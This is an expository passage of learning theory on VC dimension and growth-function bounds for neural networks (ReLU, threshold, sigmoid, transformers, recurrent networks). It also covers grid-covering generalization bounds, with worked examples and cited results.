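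Density is often easier to work with than VCdim. For example, the density of a union of two classes is the larger of their densities, so adding finitely many functions to an infinite class doesn't change its density.

A weakness of the density for error bounds is that it is 0 for every finite class, because the count stops growing. For example, the class of functions that are arbitrary on a million fixed points and 0 elsewhere has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ members and a VCdim of a million. Its density is 0, the smallest possible exponent, yet the Rademacher bound is vacuous until $N$ reaches about 1.4 million. Any network with 64-bit weights also belongs to a finite class with a density of 0.

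Adding all the thresholds on a line to that class raises the density to 1, and the count is at most $2^{1{,}000{,}000}+N+1$. The exponent of 1 is correct, but the linear term exceeds the constant only when $N$ is larger than about $10^{301{,}030}$.

Aschenbrenner and colleagues' theorem on density gives a count of $O(N^k)$ for any class with $k$ real parameters that is defined by a single formula in a weakly o-minimal theory. In such a theory, a formula with one free variable picks out finitely many unbroken stretches of the line. This excludes the sine waves, which change sign infinitely often, but allows polynomials, exponentials and the usual activation functions of neural networks. *Metric Entropy estimation using o-minimality Theory* (2015) gives the corresponding result for real-valued functions. The constant in $O(N^k)$ depends on the formula, and the theorem does not bound it.

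Usvyatsov (2019), in *On sample complexity of neural networks*, applies the theorem to networks with $W$ weights and concludes that the number of samples they need is almost linear in $W$, even where VCdim is much larger. One version of the argument replaces $O(N^W)$ by $N^W$ with no constant, which cannot be right at every sample size. Under that bound, a class that shatters $n$ points must satisfy $2^n\leq n^W$, so $n$ is at most of order $W\log W$. But Bartlett and colleagues construct networks with $L$ layers whose VCdim is at least a constant times $WL\log(W/L)$, which is larger when $L$ is large. The other version keeps an unspecified constant that may depend on the network. Uniform convergence requires a number of samples at least proportional to VCdim, so for the networks of Bartlett and colleagues that constant must grow at least in proportion to the number of layers.

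## How many labellings a neural network can produce

The relation between the exponent $d$ in a neural network's growth function and the number of weights, $W$, depends mainly on the network's depth and activation function. Neural networks lie between linear classifiers, whose VCdim is exactly $W$, and sine waves, which can produce every labelling with a single parameter.

A network consists of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result. The most common activation function is the ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(0,z)$. The units form $L$ layers, the last of which is a single output unit without an activation function. The label is 1 if the output is positive and 0 otherwise. Biases count as weights here. The number of hidden units is $U$.

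The number of labellings a network can produce on $N$ fixed sample points is at most the number of regions of weight space in which all $N$ labels stay constant. Cover counted these regions for linear classifiers, where each sample point cuts weight space along a hyperplane. For a deeper network, the cuts are curved.

### Warren's bound

If the outputs are polynomials in the weights, a theorem that Warren proved in 1968 limits the count. Take $M$ polynomials of degree at most $D$ in $W$ variables, with $M\geq W$, and record for each polynomial whether it is positive. Over all real values of the variables, the number of different sign patterns is at most

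$$2\Big(\frac{2eMD}{W}\Big)^W.$$

This is the slightly improved form that Bartlett and colleagues use.

With one variable the reason is simple. Each polynomial has at most $D$ roots, so $M$ of them together cut the line into at most $MD+1$ intervals. With $W$ variables, a typical region has a corner where $W$ of the polynomials are zero at once. There are $\binom MW$ ways to choose those polynomials, and $W$ equations of degree $D$ have at most $D^W$ isolated solutions. That suggests about $\binom MW D^W\leq(eMD/W)^W$ regions, which is Warren's bound without the two factors of 2. (This is only a heuristic. Some regions have no corners, and the actual proof counts connected components.)

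For a linear classifier there are $N$ polynomials of degree 1, so $\Pi(N)\leq2(2eN/W)^W$. This is the assumed formula $(N/W)^W$ with an extra constant of about $2e$ inside the bracket. The bound is loose. For lines in the plane and 100 points, it is 12 million labellings, while the exact count is 9,902. It implies a VC dimension of at most about $4.7W$, but the true value is $W$.

### Two ways to count for a ReLU network

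Once we specify which units are on, the output of a ReLU network is a polynomial in the weights. Otherwise it is not, because each unit switches between outputting 0 and outputting its input $z$. Bartlett and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and two hidden units, whose output is $w_3\sigma(w_1x)+w_4\sigma(w_2x)$. If both units are on, this equals $w_3w_1x+w_4w_2x$. If only the first is on, it equals $w_3w_1x$. In general, for any fixed choice of which units are on, the input to a unit in layer $i$ is a polynomial in the weights of degree at most $i$.

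One way to proceed is to consider all the on/off patterns at once, using an approach due to Goldberg and Jerrum. Put the hidden units in order and write down, for each one, a separate polynomial for every possible state of the units before it. That takes $1+2+4+\dots+2^{U-1}$ polynomials for the hidden units and $2^U$ for the output, so fewer than $2^{U+1}$ for each sample point. Their signs determine the label: the sign of the first polynomial tells us which polynomial to consult for the second unit, and so on up to the output. Warren's bound with $M=2^{U+1}N$ and $D=L$ gives

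$$\Pi(N)\;\leq\;2\Big(\frac{2^{U+2}\,e\,L\,N}{W}\Big)^{W}.$$

The exponent of $N$ is $W$, as hoped, but the constant inside the bracket is of order $2^U$, so the expression contains a factor of about $2^{UW}$. If a set of $n$ points is shattered, then $2^n\leq\Pi(n)$, so the VC dimension is at most $O(WU)$.

The other way is to go through the network layer by layer. Let $k_i$ be the number of units in layer $i$ and $W_i$ the number of weights in layers 1 to $i$. The inputs to the first layer's units, over all $N$ sample points, are $Nk_1$ polynomials of degree 1, so their signs cut the space of weights into at most $2(2eNk_1/W_1)^{W_1}$ regions. Inside any one of these regions the first layer's on/off pattern is fixed for every sample point. The inputs to the second layer are therefore polynomials of degree 2, and their signs cut the region further. Continuing to the output gives

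$$\Pi(N)\;\leq\;\prod_{i=1}^{L}2\Big(\frac{2eNk_i\,i}{W_i}\Big)^{W_i}.$$

There is no factor of $2^{UW}$ here, because the argument includes only patterns that occur. But the exponent of $N$ is now $W_1+\dots+W_L$, which Bartlett and colleagues write as $\bar LW$, where $\bar L$ is what they call the effective depth. It lies between 1 and $L$ and is large when most of the weights are near the input, since the sum counts a first-layer weight once for every layer. The resulting bound on VCdim is $O(\bar LW\log U)$, which is at most $O(WL\log W)$.

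For example, a network with 100 inputs, ten hidden layers of 100 units each, and one output has 101,101 weights and an effective depth of 6.5, so the second method gives an exponent of about 657,000. This is larger than the first method's exponent, but the second method still limits VCdim to 13 million, while the first limits it only to about 103 million. Because of its smaller exponent, the first count eventually becomes the smaller of the two, but only when $N$ reaches about $10^{56}$.

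With the layer-by-layer count, the Rademacher bound for this network drops below 1 at about 17 million samples. Assuming a count of $(eN/W)^W$ instead would lower that number to about 550,000.

### A network small enough to count exactly

The simplest useful case has one input and two hidden units:

$$y=c+v_1\sigma(a_1x+b_1)+v_2\sigma(a_2x+b_2).$$

The network has seven weights. As a function of $x$, its output consists of three straight pieces, but it can change sign at most twice. If the two units face in opposite directions, the output is convex, concave or monotone, which rules out a third sign change. If they face the same way, one outer piece is flat and only the other two can cross zero.

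The labels of $N$ ordered points therefore change at most twice from left to right. Every such labelling is possible, because the network can produce a peak $1-|x-m|$ of any width at any position, as well as the same shape upside down. There are $N-1$ gaps between neighbouring points, so

$$\Pi(N)=2\Big(1+(N-1)+\binom{N-1}{2}\Big)=N^2-N+2.$$

Lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. If four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, numbered in order around it, lines can produce 14 of their 16 labellings, all except 0101 and 1010.

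The first method uses two polynomials per sample point for the hidden units and four for the output, so its bound is $2(24eN/7)^7$. The second method gives $2(eN)^4\cdot2(4eN/7)^7$.

| $N$ | Exact count | $(N/7)^7$ | All patterns at once | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 44 | 1 | $1.0\times10^{13}$ | $9.4\times10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 92 | 12 | $1.2\times10^{14}$ | $4.8\times10^{14}$ |
| 100 | 9,902 | $1.2\times10^{8}$ | $1.2\times10^{21}$ | $4.8\times10^{25}$ |
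| 1,000 | 999,002 | $1.2\times10^{15}$ | $1.2\times10^{28}$ | $4.8\times10^{36}$ |

The two methods give upper bounds of 65 and 82 on the VC dimension, which is actually 3. Setting $d=W$ in the assumed formula gives $(N/7)^7$, which is too small from $N=7$ to $N=15$ and too large from $N=16$ onwards. The overestimate soon reaches many orders of magnitude, because the true count grows as $N^2$ rather than $N^7$.

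Part of the excess comes from redundant weights. Multiplying $a_1$ and $b_1$ by a positive number and dividing $v_1$ by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The rest comes from having a single input, so that the labels depend only on where the output crosses zero.

### Storing labels in the digits of the weights

The bounds so far are only upper bounds, and they are far too high for the small network. Bartlett and colleagues also construct ReLU networks whose VCdim is much larger than $W$. Their method, bit extraction, stores the labels in the binary digits of the weights and goes back to Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir (1998).

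The sample has $mn$ points, one for each pair $(j,i)$ with $j\leq n$ and $i\leq m$. The input for $(j,i)$ has a block of $n$ coordinates with a single 1 in position $j$, and a block of $m$ coordinates with a single 1 in position $i$. For any labelling of these points, the $m$ labels for each $j$ can be written as the binary digits of a fraction $a_j$. For example, the labels 1, 0, 1 become 0.101 in binary, or 0.625.

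The network's first unit has the weights $a_1,\dots,a_n$ on the first block, so its output is $a_j$. The following layers split this number into its digits, and the last two layers use the second block to select digit $i$, which is the correct label. Only the $n$ weights $a_j$ depend on the labels, so changing them is enough to produce all $2^{mn}$ labellings.

To extract the first binary digit of a number, the network tests whether the number is at least 1/2. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so it replaces the jump at 1/2 with a ramp steep enough to fit between two neighbouring $m$-digit numbers, which requires weights of about $2^{m+2}$. Doubling the number and subtracting the digit then brings the next digit to the front. Each digit takes a fixed number of layers and units, so $L$ layers can extract a number of digits proportional to $L$, and VCdim is of order $WL$.

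Bartlett and colleagues improve on this by extracting $r$ digits in one step. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $2^r$ equal parts and test in parallel which part contains the number. The table shows the values of their formulas for $n=1{,}000$ and $m=20$, where the network shatters 20,000 points.

| Digits per step | Weights | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,642 | 103 |
| 2 | 1,662 | 53 |
| 4 | 2,332 | 28 |

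Processing two digits at a time halves the depth and adds very few weights. Larger steps need many more weights, because the number of parallel tests doubles with each extra digit. With $r$ digits per step, where $r$ is about $\frac12\log_2(W/L)$, the construction reaches a VC dimension of order $WL\log(W/L)$. This matches the upper bound of $O(WL\log W)$ up to a constant, unless the number of layers is almost as large as the number of weights.

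Bit extraction cannot do better than this. The last binary digit of a whole number changes whenever the number goes up by 1, so a network that computes this digit for all $m$-bit numbers must have an output that crosses 1/2 at least $2^m-1$ times. But as a function of one input, a ReLU network's output has at most about $(CW/L)^L$ straight pieces, for some constant $C$, and each piece crosses 1/2 at most once. So $m$ can be at most of order $L\log(W/L)$.

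### Whether d can be set to W

The first counting method shows that, for a fixed ReLU network, the number of labellings grows no faster than $N^W$ once $N$ is large, so $W$ is a correct exponent in that sense. The formula $(N/W)^W$ is also an upper bound once $N$ is large enough. The rescaling described above lets us fix one incoming weight of each hidden unit at 1, −1 or 0, which leaves at most $W-U$ weights free. The count therefore grows no faster than $N^{W-U}$, which $(N/W)^W$ eventually exceeds.

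"Eventually" can mean a very large $N$, though. Write $V$ for the network's VCdim and suppose that $V$ is larger than $W$. Up to $N=V$ the count is $2^N$, which is more than $(N/W)^W$. Beyond that, the count is still at least $2^V$, because the growth function never decreases. $(N/W)^W$ doesn't reach $2^V$ until

$$N=W\cdot2^{V/W}.$$

For the network above, which has 1,642 weights and a VC dimension of at least 20,000, the formula is false for every $N$ from 1,642 to at least 7.6 million.

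A bound of the form $(cN/W)^W$ can hold for every network only if $c$ depends on the network. At $N=V$ the bound must be at least $2^V$, so $c$ must be at least $2^{V/W}\cdot W/V$, which is about 380 for the same network. If the construction extracts one digit at a time and $n=32m$, it has about $64m$ weights, about $13m$ units and a VCdim of at least $32m^2$. Then $V/W$ is at least about $m/2$, and $c$ must grow exponentially with the number of units. For some networks, the bound therefore requires a factor like the $2^{UW}$ in the first counting method, so that factor is not just the result of a wasteful proof.

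The UBC lecture slides *Is ERM enough?* (2023) put the VCdim of ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25 million weights and 50 layers, at more than a billion. This figure is only a rough guide, because it looks like $WL$ with the constants left out, and the lower bound behind it is for specially constructed networks. If it were right, $V/W$ would be at least 40, and the bound $(N/W)^W$ on the number of labellings would be false until $N$ reached about $3\times10^{19}$. The figure also assumes real-valued weights, whereas with 32 bits per weight the VCdim can't be more than 800 million.

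### Other activation functions

The layer-by-layer argument works for any activation function made of finitely many polynomial pieces, and the result depends on their degree. A threshold unit outputs only 0 or 1, so within a region its output doesn't vary with the weights. The inputs to each layer then depend only on that layer's own weights, so each weight counts once and the exponents add up to $W$. Threshold networks therefore come closest to satisfying the assumption that $d=W$. For the ten-layer example with 101,101 weights, switching from ReLU to threshold units lowers the bound on VCdim from 13 million to 1.7 million. But the bracket still contains a quantity that grows with the number of units, and a construction by Maass (1994) has a VCdim of order $W\log W$, so no fixed multiple of $W$ bounds the VCdim of all threshold networks.

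If the pieces are curved, as in a unit that squares its input, the degree of the output can double with every layer and so grow exponentially in $L$. The bound on VCdim depends on the degree only through its logarithm, so it gains one more factor of $L$.

The table gives the bounds for each type and includes sigmoid units for comparison. A sigmoid unit applies the smooth function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises from 0 to 1. The bounds for networks with polynomial pieces come from Bartlett and colleagues and earlier work they cite. The sigmoid bounds come from the UBC slides.

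| Activation function | Upper bounds on VCdim | Order that some networks reach |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | $O(W\log W)$ | $W\log W$ |
| ReLU and other piecewise linear | $O(WL\log W)$, $O(WU)$ | $WL\log(W/L)$, $WU$ |
| Piecewise polynomial | $O(WL^2+WL\log W)$, $O(WU)$ | $WL\log(W/L)$, $WU$ |
| Sigmoid | $O(W^2U^2)$ | $W^2$ |
| Sine | none | infinite |

A network may have nearly as many units as weights, so the sigmoid bound can be as large as $W^4$. *Erzeugunsgrad, VC-Dimension and Neural Networks with rational activation function* (2025) gives an algebraic version of the claim that $d$ is about $W$, in which VCdim is close to the dimension of the parameter space, up to logarithmic terms. These terms are logarithms of algebraic degrees, and they can be large because a deep network can have degrees exponential in its depth.

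### Why sigmoids are safe and sine waves are not

A sigmoid network's output is not a polynomial in the weights, even within a region, so Warren's bound doesn't apply. Karpinski and Macintyre replaced it with a more general theorem and obtained the first polynomial bounds on the VC dimension of these networks. Earlier work had shown only that it is finite.

Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, restate the theorem. Suppose that the label depends on the signs of $s$ smooth functions of the inputs and the $W$ weights. Fix the inputs, choose up to $W$ of the resulting functions of the weights, and set each equal to a constant. The solutions form a set in the space of weights. If this set never has more than $B$ connected pieces (leaving out degenerate choices of the constants), then

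$$\mathrm{VCdim}\;\leq\;2\log_2B+(16+2\log_2s)\,W.$$

For sine waves there is no such $B$, since $\sin(\omega x)=1/2$ has infinitely many solutions $\omega$ for any nonzero $x$. For polynomials $\log B$ is at most of order $W$ times the logarithm of the degree, which leads back to bounds like Warren's. For exponentials, a theorem of Khovanskii gives a finite $B$, but $\log B$ may grow with the square of the number of exponentials in the equations. A sigmoid network has one exponential per unit, and there are up to $W$ equations, so the number of exponentials is about $WU$ and the bound on VCdim is of order $W^2U^2$. (Khovanskii's theorem requires exponents that are linear in the variables. Karpinski and Macintyre arrange this by introducing new variables for intermediate results.)

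The same method covers all Pfaffian activation functions. These are built up in a chain, where each function's derivative is a polynomial in the variable, the function itself and earlier functions in the chain. The sigmoid $s$ is Pfaffian because $s'=s(1-s)$, and so is tanh, whose derivative is $1-\tanh^2$. Sine is not Pfaffian on the whole real line, because its derivative is cosine, whose derivative is minus sine, so neither can come before the other in a chain.

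Usvyatsov points out that some networks have infinite VC dimension even though their activation function is smooth and always increasing. Adding a tiny ripple to a smooth curve can make the VC dimension infinite, as the sine function does.

It is sufficient that a single o-minimal structure contains all the functions in the network, which is a weaker condition than being Pfaffian. As in the theorem on VC density, o-minimality means that sets on the line definable in the structure have only finitely many pieces, which excludes the sine. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, prove that any such feedforward network of fixed size has a finite VCdim, with no limit on the size of the weights. They check the condition for the standard components of modern networks, including convolutions, attention and normalisation layers.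 A recurrent network qualifies only if it runs for a fixed number of steps.

The theorem doesn't give the value of VCdim, which we need to bound the error at a particular $N$. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite sample complexity is too coarse to distinguish standard architectures, which seems right.

That number is still uncertain for sigmoid networks. Karpinski and Macintyre discuss the obstacles to an $O(W\log W)$ bound. No such bound can hold for networks in general, because Koiran and Sontag (1997), in *Neural networks with quadratic VC dimension*, showed that networks with continuous activation functions can have a VC dimension of order $W^2$. That leaves the range from $W^2$ to $W^2U^2$, and *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) notes that the upper and lower bounds for sigmoid-like networks still don't match. For graph neural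 networks, which take a graph of nodes and links as input, *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) lists bounds that are nearly linear in $W$ for piecewise polynomial units but of order $W^4$ times the square of the number of nodes for tanh. The paper attributes the difference to the limits of current mathematics, and there is no evidence that tanh networks can actually produce so many more labellings.

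The uncertainty disappears for two-layer sigmoid networks with bounded whole-number inputs and a limited number of inputs per unit. Their VCdim is of order $W$, so setting $d=W$ is correct up to a constant. When the inputs are whole numbers, $e^{-w\cdot x}$ is a product of whole-number powers of the quantities $e^{-w_i}$, and taking these quantities as the variables turns the problem back into one about polynomials. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) cites the resulting bound.

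The gap for real-valued sigmoid networks has consequences outside learning theory. Suppose a network takes $n$ bits and an index as input and must output the bit at that index. Each unit receives the $n$ bits only through one weighted sum. We can treat these sums as the adjustable weights and the index as the input. A network with $U$ units then has $U$ weights and must be able to produce all $2^n$ labellings of the $n$ possible indices, so its VCdim is at least $n$. Since the upper bound $W^2U^2$ becomes $U^4$ here, the network needs at least about $n^{1/4}$ units. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) reports that this was still the best lower bound for sigmoid networks with unrestricted weights, while the best known construction uses about $\sqrt n$ units. A VCdim bound of order $U^2$ would close the gap between these unit counts. For networks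 with only two layers, the paper raises the lower bound to about $n/\log n$.

### Transformers and recurrent networks

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, processes a sequence of $T$ tokens with the same weights at every position. It has attention layers between its ordinary layers. For each position, an attention layer scores every position it can draw on and averages their contents, weighted by the exponentials of the scores (softmax). Because the weights are shared, one might hope that VCdim doesn't depend on $T$.

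Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, determine VCdim almost exactly for transformers with hard attention, a simplified version of attention in which only the highest-scoring positions count. For ReLU transformers of this kind, they prove an upper bound of $O(LW\log(TW))$ and construct examples with VCdim of order $LW\log(TW/L)$. These match the bounds for ReLU networks except for an extra factor of $T$ inside the logarithm.

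The upper bound uses the layer-by-layer count. The signs of all pairwise score differences determine which position has the highest score, so the count must fix these signs as well as the on/off states of the ReLU units. The differences add at most on the order of $NWT^3$ polynomials in each layer. In Warren's bound the number of polynomials is inside the bracket, so the length $T$ contributes only a factor of $\log T$ to VCdim.

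The lower bound uses a version of bit extraction based on attention. The sequence positions hold every possible string of $B=\lfloor\log_2(T-1)\rfloor$ bits, and a weight stores the address of the string with the right labels. With $T=1{,}025$, a single lookup retrieves 10 labels. Each weight holds $L$ such addresses one after another, and each layer uses one and shifts the next into place.

Yang and colleagues extend the analysis to chains of thought, where a model generates $T'$ tokens one at a time before its answer. If the training data contain the complete chains, the number of samples needed is still of order $LW$ times a logarithm, now of $(T+T')W$, ignoring the dependence on accuracy. Reusing the same weights for thousands of steps adds very little to this number. But gated units, which are common in practice and multiply two quantities together, make the degree grow exponentially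 with depth and add another factor of $L$ to the upper bound.

The known bounds are much further apart for softmax, which real transformers use. Dooley and colleagues apply the theorem of Karpinski and Macintyre to softmax transformers of a fixed size and get an upper bound of $O(T^4)$. Attention uses about $T^2$ exponentials, one for each pair of positions, and Khovanskii's theorem squares this number. Their lower bound is of order $T$ and comes from a construction that uses different numerical codes for the positions in different functions. It is not known whether VCdim grows like a power of $T$ when these codes are fixed, or only like $\log T$ as with hard attention.

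Dooley and colleagues consider functions that depend only on how often each symbol occurs in the sequence. With six symbols, the number of possible combinations of frequencies grows like $T^5$, and such a function can assign any label to each combination. The class of all such functions therefore has a VC dimension of order $T^5$. This eventually exceeds the weak bound of order $T^4$, so no fixed size of transformer can compute all these functions, even with infinitely precise weights.

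For architectures that process a sequence step by step, *Indexing* (Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia, 2026) uses a bound from Anthony and Bartlett's textbook. If a classifier has $p$ parameters and computes its output in $t$ steps, each an arithmetic operation, an exponential or a comparison, its VCdim is $O(t^2p^2)$. These steps don't include square roots, so the bound doesn't directly cover the usual normalisation layers, which use them.

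They apply it to the same lookup task as above, with the $n$ bits first and the index last. A recurrent network has to compress the bits into a summary before the index arrives. The numbers in the summary then act as weights, and the final computation must have a VCdim of at least $n$. Recurrent networks, state-space models such as Mamba, and transformers with causal linear attention therefore cannot solve the task with a constant number of layers whose size grows more slowly than any power of $n$. Causal linear attention needs less compute than softmax attention and uses no later positions. A single softmax layer of constant size can solve the task. In experiments with 64 bits and up to four layers, the first three types failed to learn it in every run.

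## Covering the parameter space with a finite grid

The alternative to counting labellings is to place a finite grid in the space of weights, apply the union bound to the grid points, and use continuity to extend the bound to the networks in between. This works for any activation function, as long as a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the loss.

### How many points a ball needs

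An $\varepsilon$-cover of a set is a finite collection of points in the set such that every member of the set lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them. The points don't have to form a regular grid. The covering number is the size of the smallest $\varepsilon$-cover.

Let the set be a ball of radius $R$ in the $W$-dimensional space of weights. Long and Sedghi (2019), in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks*, prove that for $\varepsilon\leq R$ a cover needs at most $(3R/\varepsilon)^W$ points, whichever norm measures the distance. Choose points in the ball one at a time, each more than $\varepsilon$ away from all the earlier ones, until there is no room for another. Every point of the ball is then within $\varepsilon$ of a chosen point, so the chosen points form a cover. The balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around them don't overlap, and they all fit inside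 a ball of radius $R+\varepsilon/2$. Volume grows as the $W$th power of the radius, so the number of points is at most

$$\Big(\frac{R+\varepsilon/2}{\varepsilon/2}\Big)^W=\Big(1+\frac{2R}{\varepsilon}\Big)^W\leq\Big(\frac{3R}{\varepsilon}\Big)^W.$$

Volume also gives a lower bound on the size of a cover. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ has $(\varepsilon/R)^W$ times the volume of the large ball, so any cover needs at least $(R/\varepsilon)^W$ points. The exponent $W$ is therefore correct for covers of the weights.

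### From the grid to an error bound

Suppose a network with weights $w$ has a loss between 0 and 1 on every example, and that moving the weights a distance $r$ changes this loss by at most $\Lambda r$. The true loss is the expected loss on a new example, and the training loss is the average loss over the training sample.

Fix a cover of the ball before seeing any data. Hoeffding's inequality holds for averages of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, so the finite-class bound applies to the grid points. Any other network in the ball is within $\varepsilon$ of a grid point. Moving to that point changes the true loss by at most $\Lambda\varepsilon$ and the training loss by at most $\Lambda\varepsilon$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the ball has

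$$\text{gap}\;\leq\;2\Lambda\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{W\ln(3R/\varepsilon)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The proof needs no ghost sample, because the grid doesn't depend on the data.

A finer grid reduces the first term and increases the second, but only through a logarithm. The second term is at least of order $\sqrt{W/N}$, so it makes sense to bring the rounding error down to that level by setting $\varepsilon=\sqrt{W/N}/\Lambda$. (This satisfies $\varepsilon\leq R$ once $N\geq W/(R\Lambda)^2$.) The first term becomes $2\sqrt{W/N}$, and the number of grid points is at most

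$$\Big(3R\Lambda\sqrt{\frac NW}\Big)^W=\Big(\frac{9R^2\Lambda^2N}{W}\Big)^{W/2}.$$

With $d=W/2$, half the number of weights, this is $(cN/d)^d$, where $c=9R^2\Lambda^2/2$. The polynomial form is therefore a proved upper bound for the grid. It does not bound the growth function, because two networks between the same grid points can still label a point near the decision boundary differently.

The exponent is $W/2$ because the spacing shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. Four times the data halves the spacing, which doubles the number of grid points along each of the $W$ directions. The Bayesian information criterion, a classical rule for choosing between statistical models, subtracts $(W/2)\ln N$ from a model's log-likelihood for much the same reason, since $N$ samples typically determine each parameter to within about $1/\sqrt N$. In models with redundant weights, the right coefficient of $\ln N$ can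 be smaller than $W/2$. The logarithm of the number of grid points matches the criterion's penalty, but the error bound divides that logarithm by $N$ and takes a square root.

The exponent also depends on how precise the bound has to be. For networks with a training loss near zero, one wants a gap of order $W/N$, which requires a spacing of about $W/(\Lambda N)$. The grid then has about $(3R\Lambda N/W)^W$ points, so $d=W$. Long and Sedghi give a bound of this type. For any $\eta>0$ and large enough $N$, the true loss is at most $1+\eta$ times the training loss plus a constant times

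$$\frac{W\ln(R\Lambda N)+\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

For example, with $W=1{,}000$, $R=10$, $\Lambda=10$, $N=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the spacing is 0.0032 and the grid has up to $10^{3{,}977}$ points, which has a natural logarithm of 9,158. The rounding term is 0.063 and the other term is 0.068, so the gap is at most 0.13. A grid 20 times as fine raises the logarithm to 12,153 but almost eliminates the rounding error, so the bound falls to 0.081. With the best choice of spacing, the bound for these values of $W$, $R$ and $\Lambda$ drops below 1 at about 5,200 samples, or five per weight. *Basics of generalization theory* derives a similar bound and notes that it is often vacuous for deep networks, which can have far more weights than training samples.

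### What the bound requires of the network

The radius $R$ must be finite and fixed in advance. Doubling it adds $W\ln2$ to the logarithm of the grid size. Long and Sedghi avoid guessing $R$ by using a sequence of balls, each twice as large as the last, and giving each a share of $\delta$. The bound for the smallest ball that contains a trained network then applies to that network, and the extra term grows only like the logarithm of the logarithm of the radius.

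The sensitivity $\Lambda$ is a bigger problem. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. Suppose only layer $j$ changes. The layers before it multiply the length of the input by at most the product of their norms, and the layers after it multiply the length of the resulting difference by at most the product of theirs. The output therefore changes by at most the length of the input, times the spectral norm of the change in layer $j$, times the product of all the other layers' norms. If several layers change, we can change them one at a time and add the effects.

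If all $L$ layers have norm $s$, $\Lambda$ can be of order $s^{L-1}$. Its logarithm is then proportional to $L$, so the logarithm of the grid size contains a term proportional to $WL$, as the VC bounds for ReLU networks do. With 50 layers of norm 2, the product over 49 layers adds 34 per weight to the logarithm of the grid size, whereas going from a thousand samples per weight to a million adds only 3.5. For $R=100$ and $\Lambda=2^{49}$, the bound drops below 1 at about 23 samples per weight.

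Long and Sedghi replace the depth with the distance that training moves the weights. If every layer starts with norm 1 and the changes in the layers' norms add up to at most $\beta$, the product of the norms is at most $(1+\beta/L)^L\leq e^\beta$. The main term of their bound is then of order $\sqrt{W\beta/N}$ when $\beta$ is at least 5. They study convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Each filter weight counts once in $W$, so the bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a bound that scales similarly, but it limits how much each layer can stretch distances instead of how far the weights move.

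Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022), in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*, give a simple example of how covering can fail without a finite $\Lambda$. The functions $wx$, with $w$ and $x$ between 0 and 1, have a small cover, and the single function $1/y$ has a cover of size one. But the combined functions $1/(wx)$ have no finite cover, because $1/y$ magnifies differences near zero without limit. They show that adding a little Gaussian noise between the two steps can restore control over the cover's size, since noise makes nearby intermediate values hard to tell apart. They also find that for sigmoid networks, covers based on $\Lambda$ can give worse bounds than VCdim does.

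The error rate itself has no finite $\Lambda$. However small a change in the weights is, it can move the decision boundary across a sample point, and the loss at that point then jumps from 0 to 1. The usual remedy is to require a margin. For a network with a real-valued output $f(x)$, the margin on an example is $f(x)$ if the true label is 1 and $-f(x)$ if it is 0. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use the ramp loss, which is 1 for margins below 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of $\gamma$, and stays there. The ramp loss is never less than the error, so

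$$\mathrm{err}(h)\;\leq\;(\text{fraction of training points with margin below }\gamma)+\text{gap in ramp loss}.$$

The slope of the ramp is $1/\gamma$, so $\Lambda$ is $1/\gamma$ times the sensitivity of the output. Reducing $\gamma$ by a factor of ten therefore adds 2.3 per weight to the logarithm of the grid size. The bound limits how far the true error can exceed the margin score on the sample, but a network with many small margins may still have a low true error.

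The sine-wave classifiers are a useful test of the bound because they have one weight but infinite VCdim. Storing the labels of $N$ points in the frequency $\omega$, as described earlier, requires frequencies of up to about $10^N/2$. A ball containing them has $\ln(3R/\varepsilon)>2.3N$, so the bound exceeds 1, as it should. But if $|\omega|\leq1{,}000$, inputs lie in $[0,1]$ and $\gamma=0.1$, then $\Lambda=10$ and the gap in ramp loss on 10,000 samples is at most 0.034.

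The deep network considered earlier has 100 inputs, ten hidden layers of 100 ReLU units and 101,101 weights. If inputs lie between 0 and 1 and weights between −1 and 1, a lemma in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (Ou and Bölcskei, 2024) implies that changing every weight by at most $r$ changes the output by at most $11\times101^{11}\,r$. With $\gamma=1$, the grid bound drops below 1 at about 3 million samples, whereas the bound from counting labellings does so only at about 17 million. The logarithms of the two counts are fairly similar, about 59 per weight for the grid and 84 for the labellings. Most of the improvement comes from not needing a ghost sample, which reduces the required $N$ by a factor of four. However, the grid bound requires bounded weights and a margin.

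### Haussler's packing bound

The logarithm of the grid size contains $\ln N$ because the spacing depends on $N$. At a fixed spacing, the grid size doesn't depend on $N$. The same is true of Haussler's bound, which counts only labellings that differ substantially from one another.

A weaker version has a short proof. Suppose a class with VC dimension $d$ produces $M$ labellings of $N$ points, any two of which differ on at least a fraction $q$ of the points. Draw $m$ of the points at random, with replacement. Two given labellings agree on all $m$ with probability at most $(1-q)^m\leq e^{-qm}$. If $m$ is at least $(2/q)\ln M$, this probability is at most $1/M^2$. There are fewer than $M^2/2$ pairs, so some choice of $m$ points keeps all $M$ labellings distinct. The Sauer–Shelah lemma then gives $M\leq(em/d)^d$, provided $m\geq d$. This bound doesn't depend on the original sample size $N$, because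 $m$ depends only on $M$ and $q$.

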